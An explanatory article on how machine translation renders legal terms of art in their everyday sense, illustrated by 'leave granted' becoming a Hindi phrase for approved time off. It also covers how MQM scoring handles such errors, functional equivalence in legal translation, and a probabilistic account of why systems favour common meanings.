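# Machine Translation of Legal Terms of Art: Fluent Errors and How to Evaluate Them

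## What happens when a legal term is translated with its everyday meaning?

Lawyers use many ordinary words in special senses, and machine translation sometimes gives such a word its ordinary sense instead. The resulting sentence can be grammatical and natural and still misstate the law. Judges in India have told one example several times since 2024. AI software translated Justice K.V. Viswanathan's first Supreme Court judgment into Hindi. The English judgment began with "leave granted", meaning permission to appeal, but the Hindi began with "chutti swikriti", which means "time off approved". *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026), from the Indian legal news site Bar and Bench, reports the story from a speech he gave at an arbitration event.

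He had told the story before, in court, on 12 August 2024. According to LawChakra's *'Leave Granted' Becomes 'Chutti Sweekaar'*, the judges had just delivered a judgment in a case where English translations of Hindi court records contained several mistakes, and he was urging the lawyers present to be careful with words. *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence* (Dhumale, 2024) gives his Hindi as "chhutti sweekaar" (holiday approved) and adds a reply from Justice B.R. Gavai, who offered "avkaash sweekrit" (vacation approval). A month later, then Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud gave another version, "avkash prapt hua", according to The Telegraph Online's *AI will translate 37,000 SC judgments since 1947 to regional languages* (2024). None of these reports identifies the software, so the error can't be attributed to a particular product. The four Hindi wordings may come from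 four separate outputs, or from fewer that the judges remembered differently. The story is an anecdote from people well placed to know, so it is good evidence that the error happens with a very common phrase, but it doesn't show how often.

"Leave granted" means that the Supreme Court of India has agreed to hear an appeal. Under Article 136 of the Indian Constitution, a party who has lost elsewhere has no right to an appeal there and must ask permission by filing a special leave petition. "Leave" here is an old word for permission. The court may dismiss the petition at the outset without giving reasons. If it grants leave, the petition becomes a full appeal and, as Bar and Bench explains, the court must then deliver a reasoned judgment.

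"Leave granted" records that the court has agreed to hear the case as an appeal, but a litigant who reads Hindi and no English would learn from the translation that someone's holiday has been approved. She would probably be puzzled and read on if the dispute were over land, but if it were over an employee's unauthorised absence, the line would look like a ruling that approved the time off. The surrounding text offers little help, because Supreme Court Cases' *Latest Judgments of Supreme Court* shows one judgment after another whose first numbered paragraph contains only those two words. The audience is not small. LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026) reports that a single High Court has made 100,000 judgments available in Hindi with AI assistance.

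### Terms of art and semi-technical terms

A term of art is a word or phrase with a fixed technical meaning in law. Some, such as "estoppel" (a rule that can stop people from going back on a position that others have relied on), are rarely used outside law. Others are also everyday words. "Consideration" means thoughtfulness in ordinary English, but in contract law it is whatever one party gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise. The 2002 textbook *Legal Translation Explained*, by Enrique Alcaraz Varó and Brian Hughes, calls a term of art "semi-technical" if it also has one or more meanings "in the everyday world". "Consideration" and "leave" are both semi-technical terms.

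*Machine translation and legal terminology*, Killman's survey of research on the subject, gives "complaint" as an example of a word with both everyday and legal meanings. In everyday English, a complaint is a statement that something is wrong or unsatisfactory. In American law, it can also be the document with which a plaintiff opens a lawsuit, or a document in which the lead investigator of an alleged federal crime sets out probable cause, sometimes because that is quicker than getting a grand jury indictment. A translator who recognises "complaint" as a legal term therefore still has to find out which document the text is about. The related term "information" may be even more misleading, because in a federal criminal case it means a document in which a prosecutor files charges.

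Alcaraz Varó and Hughes hold that semi-technical terms are harder to recognise than wholly technical ones. This is plausible because a translator who has never seen "estoppel" will look it up, but she already has a meaning in mind for "complaint" and nothing prompts her to doubt it.

Phrases can mislead in the same way as single words. Killman gives two Spanish examples: "causas de" can mean "grounds for" in a legal text, where a general reader would expect "causes of", and "acción infundada" means unmeritorious proceedings, though "unfounded action" is the obvious guess. For an earlier study, he had collected 621 terms and phrases from summaries of civil judgments by Spain's Supreme Court, all of which had needed research during a translation job. He counted 126 as semi-technical, about a fifth, and 331 as purely legal. But many of the others also contained an ambiguous word or meant something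 other than the sum of their parts, and by that wider test 370 of the 621 depended on context. He picked the items for their difficulty, so the proportions describe the hard part of a legal text and are little guide to its vocabulary as a whole.

### Four ways to get a legal term wrong

An everyday-sense error is the translation of a legal term of art with its ordinary meaning, as when "leave granted" is translated as an approved holiday. Killman gives another example, the Spanish word "abordaje". In Spanish maritime law it means a collision between ships, but elsewhere it commonly means boarding, as when pirates or inspectors board a vessel. He gave several systems a sentence from one of the Spanish summaries, which explains that Spanish domestic law governs a collision when the ships are Spanish and the collision happened in Spanish waters. The neural version of Google Translate that he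 tested translated the word correctly the first time ("collision liability"), but later in the sentence it wrote that the rule applied when "the boarding has taken place in Spanish jurisdictional waters". Read on its own, that clause is a fluent and plausible rule about boarding ships. DeepL, a competing system, wrote "collision" all three times.

Three other errors with legal terms look similar and need separate treatment, because different people notice them and different tests catch them.

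A translator can also choose a real legal term that is the wrong one. Killman points out that larceny in the United States covers more than "hurto", its usual Spanish translation. Spanish law reserves "hurto" for theft without force, so larceny that involved breaking into a building or vehicle would be "robo" in Spain. A translator who uses "hurto" for a theft from a car with a smashed window has therefore named the wrong Spanish crime. Killman uses this example to illustrate a difficulty for translators, and it does not come from machine output. Mistaking a criminal complaint for a civil one would be a similar error. Identifying such errors depends on deciding which term in the target legal system has the same function as the source term (its functional equivalent), and people can disagree about that in a way they cannot when a legal term is translated with its everyday meaning.

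An invented literal rendering results when each word of a legal phrase is translated separately and the resulting phrase is not a term of the target law. The Spanish "acción ejecutiva" means enforcement proceedings, typically to collect a debt. Translated word for word, it becomes "executive action", which is again Killman's own illustration and not the output of a system. An English reader will more likely think of a president's decree, so the error resembles the everyday-sense one. The two differ in the source of the wrong meaning, since "holiday" is an established meaning of "leave", whereas "executive action", in the sense of a government measure, is a by-product of translating the parts.

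Finally, a system can leave a term untranslated. The sentence about ship collisions opens with the abbreviations "STS" and "RC", for "sentencia del Tribunal Supremo" (judgment of the Supreme Court) and "recurso de casación" (an appeal to that court on points of law). DeepL and both the older and newer Google systems copied them into English unchanged. Human translators sometimes keep a foreign term when the target language has no close equivalent, but they normally explain it.

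### Why the everyday-sense error escapes notice

Of these four errors, the untranslated term is the easiest to spot, because an English reader sees that "STS" is foreign and can ask somebody about it. A literal rendering often sounds a little odd, at least to a lawyer. A wrong legal term is harder to notice, though a Spanish lawyer who reads "hurto" and then a description of a smashed window has reason to be suspicious. An everyday-sense error may give the reader no sign at all, because the words are common, the grammar is sound, and the meaning is one that people do express in that language.

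The proper check is to compare the translation with the source, but the person who depends on the translation cannot do this because she does not read the source language. A bilingual friend may not help much either, since he may know "leave" only as time off. Catching the error requires knowing both languages and enough law to recognize that the word has a legal sense. Justice Viswanathan knew both languages and the law, and he had written the English sentence himself.

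The well-known examples tend to be absurd, which should affect how much weight they are given. People retell the translation of "leave granted" as a holiday because it is funny in a Supreme Court judgment. They have less reason to repeat an error that produces a sensible statement, such as the rule about boarding ships. The harmful errors, which a careful reader is less likely to question, are probably under-represented.

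Better software has made these errors harder to notice. Killman compares translations of an article of the Mexican Civil Code on absolute nullity, the invalidity of a legal act from the start. In a 2006 study, Babel Fish, a free web translator that worked from hand-written rules, produced a translation in which nullity "does not prevent that the act produces provisionally its effects". DeepL's neural system corrected the grammar, with "does not prevent the act from provisionally producing its effects". Yet in both versions a judge's pronouncement leaves those effects "destroyed", where the professional translation has them "retroactively abolished" upon an adjudication of nullity, and Killman concludes that the problems of legal phrasing remain. This slip is mild, but readers who stumbled over the older output knew not to rely on it, while readers of the newer output lack that warning and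 trust it more than they should.

### How evaluators score a translation

The improvement from Babel Fish to DeepL was in fluency, which is how naturally the translation reads. Fidelity is how far the translation keeps the meaning of the source text. Anyone who knows the target language can judge fluency from the translation alone, but judging fidelity requires the source text or some substitute for it. "Chutti swikriti" is fluent but completely fails to keep the meaning of the source.

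Evaluators usually compare a machine translation with a reference translation, which is a human translation of the same source text. Researchers mostly make this comparison with a metric, a program that gives a translation a quality score. Metrics cost little to run and can score thousands of sentences in minutes, so developers use them for most routine testing of translation systems. Some metrics use only the source text and the machine translation, without a reference. Researchers also need to check the metrics themselves, normally against human judgments.

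Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the most influential scheme for collecting human judgments. A trained linguist compares the source and target texts, marks each error, and assigns it a category and a severity. MQM began in an EU-funded project and dates from 2014. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) describe its current form in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*. They report that the Conference on Machine Translation, which holds yearly competitions between systems from many research groups, has used MQM for its official human evaluation since 2021.

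The standard error categories don't include one for everyday-sense errors. W3C, the web standards body that hosted the MQM scheme, lists the main categories in *MQM Top Level (2020-06-06)* (2020). "Wrong term" is under Terminology, while "Mistranslation" and "Untranslated" are under Accuracy. A term left in Spanish goes under "Untranslated". An approved holiday could go under "Wrong term" or "Mistranslation", and "hurto" for "robo" would most naturally be a "Wrong term". Transius, a University of Geneva centre that studies legal and institutional translation, has its own error scheme, which puts terminology under a different heading, concerned with whether the translation suits its purpose. MQM users may add their own subtypes, but unless they add one for everyday-sense errors, the totals won't show how many terminology errors were of this kind.

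Severity matters more for the final score. In the definitions that Lommel and colleagues give, a minor error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is. A major error seriously affects those qualities, for instance through a significant change in meaning. A critical error makes the entire text unfit for its purpose, or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. There is also a neutral level for matters of taste. The default weights are 0 for neutral, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for critical. Evaluators add up the points, after multiplying by a further weight if they want some categories to count for more, and divide by the length of the text. With *P* for the penalty points and *W* for the number of words, the basic score is

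$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{P}{W}\right)$$

The client sets the pass mark. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client for legal translation might require a score of 99.5, which allows five penalty points per thousand words, while a client who needs informal technical help translated might accept 97.2.

It is worth putting "leave granted" through this formula. Suppose the translation of a judgment is flawless except for that one phrase. The score then depends only on the severity that the annotator chose and on the length of the judgment:

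| Severity of the single error | 1,000 words | 5,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (1 point) | 99.90 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Major (5 points) | 99.50 | 99.90 | 99.95 |
| Critical (25 points) | 97.50 | 99.50 | 99.75 |

With a pass mark of 99.5, a translation whose only error is marked major passes even if the judgment is just 1,000 words long. If the error is marked critical, a short judgment fails but any judgment of 5,000 words or more passes, though the error misleads the litigant just as much at either length. Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated version of the score, which spreads out the scores near 100 to make differences easier to read. Calibration does not change the number of points allowed per thousand words, so the same translations pass.

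Many organisations get round this by adding a rule that one critical error fails the whole text. The result then depends on whether the annotator calls an error critical, and the definitions leave room for argument. Translating "leave" as "holiday" in the first line of a forty-page judgment hardly makes the translation unfit for a reader who wants to know who won, but it does for one who wants to know whether the Supreme Court took the case as an appeal. *Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, says that the same error may be critical in one translation project and minor in another, so each project needs its own scoring scheme. Transius makes a similar point about legal texts, where even a punctuation mark can have a critical effect in a sensitive passage.

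Weights for minor, major and critical errors also vary. *LQM* (2026), a more linguistically detailed scheme, keeps the standard 1, 5 and 25. The European Parliament's translation service, whose texts are largely legislative, uses 50, 150 and 1,500, according to the Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), so a critical error carries the penalty of ten major ones instead of five. Researchers who compare general-purpose systems have gone the other way. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context and annotators would separate major from critical errors subjectively. In that study, only a passage too bad to count as a translation loses 25 points. A mistranslation such as "an approved holiday" would lose 5, the same as a serious grammatical mistake. That is reasonable for news or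 web text, where few single words have consequences, but not for court documents.

All of this assumes that the annotator notices the error. A linguist who does not know the legal sense of "leave" will mark nothing, and the translation will score 100. She may not even reach the line, because evaluators seldom read the whole text. Lommel and colleagues give 500 to 20,000 words as the usual range for a sample and warn that errors do not spread evenly through a text. "Leave granted" typically occurs once, at the top of a judgment, so a reviewer who checks a random tenth of the sentences has a one-in-ten chance of reading it.

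## What counts as a correct translation of a legal term?

A reviewer who knows the law and both languages can see that "holiday" is a wrong translation of "leave" when it means a court's permission. She can also give the right one, because the English judgment and its Hindi version describe the same step in the same court, and Hindi has a common word for permission, "anumati". Most legal terms are harder to judge. No Spanish offence has quite the same boundaries as American larceny, so any Spanish translation will be inexact, and scholars have disagreed for decades about how to choose one. This disagreement affects evaluation, because nobody can mark a translation wrong without some idea of what would be right.

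### Why legal terms rarely match

Legal terms in Spanish and English do not name the same things in the way that "sodio" and "sodium" name the same element. The *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Legal Terminology* attributes this to the "localness" of legal concepts: legislators define them, judges interpret them, and lawyers trained in one country share an understanding of them that lawyers elsewhere lack. A term is called system-bound if its concept or institution exists in only one legal system. The usual example is the English "trust", in which one person holds property for the benefit of another.

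The gaps are widest between common law and civil law. In common law, used in England and most of its former colonies, judges develop much of the law case by case, while civil law, used in continental Europe and Latin America, rests on codes. Gémar (2002), in *Le plus et le moins-disant culturel du texte juridique*, finds that the two share many roughly equivalent features but also differ in ways that make some terms risky or even impossible to translate.

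The Dutch comparative lawyer Gérard-René de Groot (1987), in *The point of view of a comparative lawyer*, concluded that legal translation rests on comparative law, and that its difficulty depends mainly on how different the two legal systems are and only secondarily on how different the languages are. He thought translating German civil law into Japanese was manageable because Japan had adopted much of it, while translating it into Dutch was easy to get wrong because the languages are similar but the laws differ. Legal terms can need translating even within one language. In the Netherlands of 1987, an "arrondissementsrechtbank" was an ordinary court of first instance, while in Belgium it was a panel of court presidents that decided which court should hear a case.

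De Groot concludes that a translator should translate from one legal language into another, not into everyday speech. De Groot and van Laer (2006), in *The Dubious Quality of Legal Dictionaries*, add that the translator must choose one target legal system and keep to it. An instruction to translate "into Dutch" is incomplete, because the translator needs to know whether readers will have Dutch or Belgian law in mind.

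Within the chosen legal system, translators are usually advised to look for a functional equivalent. In *Functional Equivalence and Legal Dynamism*, Steurs and Id-youss quote Susan Sarcevic's standard 1989 definition of this as a term for a concept or institution of the target system that has "the same function" as the source concept. They think this more flexible notion should replace the search for strict equivalence between legal systems.

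Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, argued in the 1960s that a translation should affect its readers much as the original affected its own. He called this "dynamic equivalence" and later renamed it "functional equivalence". The legal version of the idea owes at least as much to comparative law, where Konrad Zweigert held that two institutions are comparable only if they solve the same factual problem. Nida's test of the effect on readers can give a different result from Zweigert's test of what institutions do. A word that names an English institution can be easy for an English reader to understand, but it can also mislead her into assuming that the foreign institution is like the English one.

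### Comparing two concepts feature by feature

Sarcevic, in *Terminological Incongruency in Legal Dictionaries for Translation*, begins the comparison with a practical problem rather than the word. To translate the French "hypothèque", a lawyer would ask how a borrower in a common-law country pledges security for a debt, instead of asking for the English word as a linguist would. That leads to "mortgage" as a candidate.

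The analyst then works out the characteristics of each concept from legislation, court decisions and scholarly writing, since law dictionaries seldom define terms fully enough. She separates the essential characteristics from the incidental ones. Finally she compares the two concepts on their function, on their scope (the situations each covers) and on their legal effect (what changes when the concept applies). She should also check that they belong to the same branch of law, because the branch determines which other rules come into play. For Sarcevic's example the result is:

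| | Secures payment of a debt | Covers land and buildings | Covers movable property | Transfers ownership to the creditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothèque | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mortgage | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Two concepts can overlap by intersection, where each has characteristics that the other lacks, or by inclusion, where one has all the characteristics of the other and some more. Sarcevic calls them near equivalents when the overlap is large or the extra characteristics are insignificant, but she warns that this is rare between legal systems. Most functional equivalents are only partially equivalent. If the translator can't correct the difference satisfactorily, Sarcevic would treat the pair as non-equivalent and look for another solution.

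"Hypothèque" and "mortgage" differ in the property they cover and in their legal effect. A translator can write "mortgage" for "hypothèque" wherever the context makes clear that the property is land, as an American translator of the French Civil Code did. The reverse doesn't always work, because a mortgage of movable goods is not a hypothèque. Correcting for the difference in legal effect takes more words. Sarcevic cites a dictionary that translates the strict common-law "mortgage" as "hypothèque translative", a hypothèque that transfers title.

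The table describes the mortgage in what she calls its strict sense. In England, legislation that took effect in 1926 ended the mortgaging of freehold land by transfer of ownership, and many American states also treat a mortgage as a charge on the property. For an English mortgage of a house today, the last cell would be "no", and the two concepts would be much closer. So the grade applies to a pair of concepts in two named jurisdictions at a particular date, and a bilingual word list doesn't record the jurisdictions or the date.

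Sarcevic gives no threshold for when an overlap is large enough. TransLegal, a publisher of legal dictionaries, uses a simpler rule. A local term and an English one are near equivalents if they share purpose, scope and legal effect, and partial equivalents if they share the purpose and one of the other two. Partial equivalents may need an explanation in the translation. The strict mortgage and the hypothèque share a purpose but differ in legal effect, so they are partial equivalents only if "land only" and "land and goods" count as similar scopes. Competent lawyers could disagree about that.

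Evidence from practice suggests that near equivalents, the top grade on Sarcevic's scale, are rare. *Translating legal terminology and phraseology* (Prieto Ramos, 2021) describes a study by Vilelmini Sosoni and John O'Shea of 20 Greek notarial deeds that five qualified legal translators had put into English for English property buyers. Sosoni and O'Shea graded the ten most frequent property terms. Five had partial equivalents and five had no equivalent. The translators' choices were mostly justifiable in context but not always consistent, even within one deed. Common law and civil law differ sharply on property, so near equivalents might be more common in other branches of law.

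Biel's *Organization of Background Knowledge Structures in Legal Language and Related Translation Problems* shows a limit of feature lists. She treats a term as a prompt that calls up connected knowledge in a trained reader. "Tort of negligence", for example, calls up the rule that a claimant can recover damages if the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, the claimant suffered a loss, the time limit for suing has not passed, and no defence applies. Five of the six dictionaries she checked give "Zarząd" as the Polish for "Board of Directors". But a board of directors both manages a company and supervises its management, while Polish company law gives supervision to a separate body. The two terms correspond well enough in a list of company organs, but a Polish reader would get the wrong idea of who supervises the managers.

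### Larceny, hurto and robo

The same steps apply to "larceny", Killman's example of an American offence that can be either hurto or robo in Spain. All three serve to punish taking other people's property. They differ in scope, because the Spanish Penal Code separates hurto from robo by the use of force, and robo also covers taking a bag from someone by violence or threats.

Larceny therefore includes hurto and overlaps with robo. Both Spanish terms are partial equivalents, so the translator has to choose between them based on the facts. The choice matters because Spanish law punishes robo more severely, and a Spanish reader will judge the seriousness of the crime by the word. In the other direction, an American who reads "robbery", the natural-looking translation of "robo", would think that a thief who had only smashed a car window had attacked or threatened someone.

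A criminal record may list only "larceny, 2009", without the facts needed to choose between "hurto", which might understate the crime, and "robo", which might overstate it. The translator can then keep the English word and add a short description, such as "an offence of taking another person's property". This is less elegant but avoids specifying what the source leaves open.

The correct translation can also depend on the target legal system. Mexico's Federal Penal Code uses "robo" for taking another person's movable property without right or consent, whether or not the thief used force. A shoplifter's larceny is therefore "hurto" for a reader in Madrid but "robo" for one in Mexico City. An evaluator who doesn't check where the reader lives may mark a correct "robo" as an error.

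### Consideration, contraprestación and causa

"Consideration" is more difficult because its nearest Spanish counterparts each match a different part of its meaning. In English law, a promise is binding as a contract only if the other side gives or promises something in return, unless the promise is in a deed, a formal signed document. "Consideration" means both the thing given in return and the legal requirement that there be one.

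Spanish "contraprestación" means what one party provides in exchange for what the other provides, such as the price in a sale. It shares this idea of exchange with the English term "consideration", but not the legal effect, because Spanish law doesn't make a contraprestación a general condition for a binding contract.

The Spanish term "causa" only partly matches "consideration" in English contract law. Article 1261 of the Spanish Civil Code requires a contract to have consent, a definite object and a causa. Under Article 1274, each party's causa in a contract of exchange is what the other provides or promises, which comes close to consideration. In a purely generous contract, however, the causa is the generosity itself, which would not count as consideration.

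Suppose a man agrees, seriously but for no payment, to sell his neighbour's car for her, and then does nothing. In England she has no claim in contract because she gave no consideration. In Spain the agreement can be a contract of mandate, under which one person acts for another. Under the Civil Code, a mandate is presumed to be unpaid and the person who accepts it must carry it out, so the contract has a causa even though there is no contraprestación.

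| | Names what a party gives in exchange | Can exist when one side gives nothing | A contract generally fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consideration | yes | no | yes, except in a deed |
| Contraprestación | yes | no | no |
| Causa | in contracts of exchange | yes | yes |

"Contraprestación" and "causa" are both partial equivalents of "consideration", and which one to use depends on which part of the concept the sentence needs. If a contract says that the seller will transfer her shares "in consideration of" a payment, "como contraprestación por" and the plainer "a cambio de" (in exchange for) are both right, because the sentence is only about the exchange. If an English judgment says that a promise was unenforceable "for want of consideration", neither term works alone. "Falta de contraprestación" leaves a Spanish lawyer wondering why that should matter, and "falta de causa" suggests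 that the promise would have been enforceable if it had been made out of generosity. A careful translator could keep the English word and explain that English law requires something in return for a promise to be enforceable.

The word-for-word Spanish translation of "for lack of consideration" is "por falta de consideración", which in ordinary Spanish means "out of a lack of thoughtfulness". This would make it appear that the court refused to enforce a promise because someone was inconsiderate.

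### When no term matches

De Groot and van Laer describe three ways out when the target system offers no acceptable equivalent.

The translator can keep the source term, perhaps with a note. Biel points out that this refers the reader accurately to the foreign system and protects the translator from a charge of inaccuracy, but makes the text harder to understand. It works better for terms from well-known languages. Polish readers may understand "common law", while few English readers would understand a Polish term. De Groot and van Laer warn that a text with too many borrowings becomes a heap of foreign words held together by prepositions.

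The translator can also describe the concept. A good description is practically a definition and works for both lawyers and lay readers, but a twelve-word phrase is too long to repeat forty times in a contract.

A translator can also use a new term. De Groot and van Laer call a term new if the chosen target legal system doesn't use it, even if the word itself is old. They say the term must not already mean something else in that system, and a lawyer there must be able to get some idea of its meaning. The first condition rules out translating "common law" as "droit commun", which has a very different meaning in French law. They recommend taking terms from Roman law, the target country's own past law, or another system that uses the same language. For example, the English text of an EU regulation on jurisdiction uses the Roman-law term "right in rem" to translate the continental "droit réel",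 a right in property that holds against everyone. A translator might borrow "hypothec" from Quebec's English for the Spanish "hipoteca", but readers in England would need an explanation.

A literal translation can name the wrong legal concept. Biel notes that some dictionaries translate "limited partnership" word for word as "spółka z ograniczoną odpowiedzialnością", which is the Polish name for a limited company. In a limited partnership at least one partner is normally liable for all the firm's debts, so the mistake could cost a creditor money. De Groot and van Laer accept a literal rendering on its own only if it is an equivalent, an understandable paraphrase or a useful new term. The literal renderings that machine translation invents are seldom any of these.

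### Does a functional equivalent mislead the reader?

The main complaint about functional equivalents is that a familiar domestic term makes the reader assume the domestic rule applies. *Functional and formal equivalence in legal translation*, a post on the legal translator's blog Transblawg, quotes a 2000 article by Malcolm Harvey, who teaches translation in Lyon. His example is the French "tribunal d'instance", a lower civil court that France has since abolished. Learners like to call it a "Magistrates' Court", which sounds odd in a French setting and is misleading because English magistrates deal mostly with crime. *How equivalent is equivalence in Arabic‑English legal translation?* makes the same complaint about Arabic legal terms, where an English functional equivalent can mask the differences between the concepts.

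De Groot and van Laer go further, treating shared function as necessary but not sufficient. French courts resolve some cases through "erreur" (mistake) that German courts resolve through "Wegfall der Geschäftsgrundlage", a doctrine about the collapse of the basis of a transaction. Yet they say that no context would justify translating one as the other, because the doctrines occupy such different places in their legal systems. Sarcevic, whom later writers often cite for functional equivalence, mostly agrees. She requires translators to check an equivalent's legal effect and branch of law, and would reject one whose differences they can't compensate for. In 1985 she called functional equivalence misleading for the translation of laws.

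Martin Weston, a translator at the European Court of Human Rights, called functional equivalence the ideal method. His view conflicts less with criticism of the method than it seems to, because much depends on who is reading. Harvey finds functional equivalents appropriate in novels, newspaper articles and political speeches, where fluency matters more than strict accuracy, but potentially misleading in documents for lawyers. Biel draws on a similar distinction, under which a translation should bring out the differences for readers who know the source culture and build on similarities for readers who don't.

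Defenders can also answer that requiring legal concepts to be identical would make translation impossible. De Groot cites the Dutch scholar I. Kisch, who considered whether French "mariage" and German "Ehe" are equivalents when the grounds for divorce differ. Kisch thought that refusing to translate one as the other would be a sin of perfectionism. In his view, the translator may use the term if the concepts agree in substance, which is a pragmatic judgment. This reply is convincing for marriage, where the shared core is large and readers expect details to vary by country, but it doesn't work for "Magistrates' Court".

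Another reply is that a translator can use the familiar term and clarify it with an adjective, a note or a description. How much she should clarify is disputed. Biel reports that the code for Polish sworn translators lets them assume that readers know legal systems differ, so they need not explain the differences, while Sarcevic wants translators to compensate for differences whenever they can. The Polish assumption is reasonable for a law firm but doubtful for a litigant reading a machine-translated judgment that has no notes.

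### Three settings with different standards

Even in translation between legal systems, finding a functional counterpart is "not an end in itself", as Prieto Ramos (2022) writes in *Legal translation*. He contrasts a Scottish divorce decree translated for use in Spain with a contract between an American retailer and a Mexican supplier. The decree's reader needs to recognise Scottish courts and concepts, so the translation should keep them visible. The contract will bind both parties in both languages, so its terms have to work in either jurisdiction.

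Switzerland, Canada, Belgium and Finland each state one body of law in more than one language, as does Hong Kong, which has common law in English and Chinese. De Groot expects translation to be relatively easy in these places, because the same legal system fixes the meaning of both terms. But the languages are also used in other legal systems. "Baurecht" is a correct German translation of the Dutch "recht van opstal", a right to own a building on someone else's land, only in Swiss law. In Germany, "Baurecht" means building law. De Groot notes that Canada shares one legal system only in part, because Quebec has civil law and the other provinces have common law. Federal statutes may be closer to a single system.

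In these countries, both versions of a statute are often equally authentic, and neither is officially the translation. Gotti connects this with the principle of legal equivalence, which judges a text by the legal effects it will have. Harvey (2002), in *What's so Special about Legal Translation?*, reports that Sarcevic's 1997 book *New Approach to Legal Translation* replaces fidelity to the source text with fidelity to the "uniform intent" of the single instrument, so that courts will reach the same result from either version. Harvey agrees that this works for parallel statutes but finds it hard to apply to everyday jobs, such as police documents for refugees or witness statements. He seems right, since a witness statement has no legislative intent to preserve, and a translator who improved its legal effect would be falsifying evidence.

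EU law has its own concepts, distinct from those of its member states. Killman notes that some began as national concepts and changed meaning when they became EU concepts. Terms for EU concepts should be translated consistently throughout EU law because, according to an EU translation specialist quoted by Prieto Ramos, different translations of one term may make readers think that they denote different concepts. EU institutions share a term base, IATE, and the handbook's *Introduction* reports that it had 838,908 entries in 2022.

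A literal or unfamiliar translation that would be wrong between two national systems may therefore be required, and a natural national term may be wrong because it brings in national law. The need to avoid using one term for two things also affects translations of national texts. Weston translated "Conseil des ministres", the French cabinet, as "Cabinet", partly because "Council of Ministers" was already the name of a European body. In practice, terms are not always translated uniformly. Prieto Ramos describes Francesca Seracini's study of 31 EU labour-law directives and regulations, which found considerable variation in how the Italian versions translated multi-word English terms.

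### What this means for an evaluator

A legal term in a given passage usually has a set of acceptable translations, which depends on the target legal system, the reader and the purpose of the translation. Several phrases may be acceptable in a contract translated for a foreign buyer, while EU legislation may prescribe a single one.

| Source phrase | Target and use | Acceptable | Everyday-sense error |
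|---|---|---|---|
| "larceny" (shoplifting) | judgment for a reader in Spain | "hurto" | none, as the word has no everyday sense |
| "larceny" (shoplifting) | the same judgment for a reader in Mexico | "robo" | none |
| "in consideration of" a price | contract for a Spanish buyer | "como contraprestación por", "a cambio de" | "en consideración a" (out of regard for) |
| "for want of consideration" | English judgment for a Spanish lawyer | "consideration" with an explanation, or a description of the requirement | "por falta de consideración" (out of thoughtlessness) |
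| "leave granted" | Indian judgment into Hindi | a phrase with "anumati" (permission) | "chutti swikriti" (time off approved) |

A single reference translation records only one of the acceptable translations. A system that produces another has made no error, and an evaluation that deducts points for the difference measures agreement with one translator. The evaluator also has to decide on the target legal system and the purpose before scoring, because whether "robo" is right depends on an instruction that the translation system may never have received. The acceptable translations can also change when the law does. De Groot warned in the 1980s that a new Dutch civil code would make dictionaries out of date, and Prieto Ramos points to reforms of Spanish criminal procedure in 2015 and of the French courts in 2019. Any glossary used as an answer key can go out of date in the same way.

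A translation of the everyday sense belongs to none of these sets. A borrowed word refers the reader to the foreign concept, a description explains it, a functional equivalent names the closest concept in the target legal system, and a new term gives it a label. All four are ways of conveying the legal concept, well or badly, and Weston, Sarcevic and de Groot disagree about which of them serves which reader. "Chutti swikriti" (holiday approval) doesn't convey permission to appeal in any jurisdiction or for any purpose. Lawyers who disagree about how to translate "causa" should therefore agree that "chutti swikriti" is wrong, so evaluators can test for everyday-sense errors without first settling what the best translation is.

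The rule excludes a meaning, so it can't be turned into a list of forbidden words. "Permission" is an everyday word, but it conveys the legal sense of "leave" perfectly well. In "after careful consideration of the evidence", the everyday sense is the right one, because the phrase has nothing to do with contracts. American judges are generally expected to read statutory words in their ordinary meaning, so a word that looks like a term of art in a statute may not be one. A coinage can be a borderline case. For example, a translator could write "consideración" in a Spanish contract and define it there as whatever a party gives in return for a promise. With this definition the word is awkward but acceptable, although the same word made nonsense of the English judgment. It would fail de Groot and van Laer's test without the definition, because a Spanish lawyer would get no idea of the concept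 from the word alone.

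## Why do translation systems choose the everyday meaning, and how often?

Translation systems learn from text that people have already translated, and in most of that text "leave" means time off or going away. A system is likely to produce the legal sense only if its training data contained enough examples of it and the input contains a clue to it. "Leave granted" is rare outside court documents, and its two words give the system little context.

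### How a common meaning beats a rare one

Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a starting expectation with new evidence, gives a rough model of the choice:

$$\frac{P(\text{legal}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{everyday}\mid\text{context})} = \frac{P(\text{legal})}{P(\text{everyday})}\times\frac{P(\text{context}\mid\text{legal})}{P(\text{context}\mid\text{everyday})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the uses of "leave" in the training text have the legal sense and the rest have an everyday one. Without any context, the odds of the legal sense are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If the surrounding words are 20 times as common around the legal sense as around the everyday one, the odds rise to 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%. The everyday sense is still more likely, although the context points quite clearly to the law. The two senses are equally likely when the context favours the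 legal sense 49 to 1, and at 500 to 1 the probability of the legal sense is about 91%.

| Context favours the legal sense by | Probability if 2% of uses are legal | Probability if 20% of uses are legal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (no clue) | 2% | 20% |
| 20 to 1 | 29% | 83% |
| 500 to 1 | 91% | 99% |

The last column shows what would happen if court documents made up 20% of the training text instead of 2%. A clue that was too weak at 2% would then be easily strong enough.

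Translation software normally outputs the translation it scores as most likely. If it gives the legal sense of a phrase a probability of 29% and the everyday sense a higher one, it will therefore choose the everyday sense every time the phrase appears in that kind of context, rather than getting it right 29% of the time. A court that ran ten thousand judgments through the same system could get the same wrong phrase at the top of all of them.

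A system can also choose the everyday meaning because the legal sense has several acceptable translations that divide its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system gives the legal sense of "consideration" a probability of 60%, split equally among "contraprestación", "causa" and a description of the concept. Each then has 20%. If the everyday sense has the other 40% and only one obvious translation, "consideración", the system will choose that word even though the legal sense is more likely overall.

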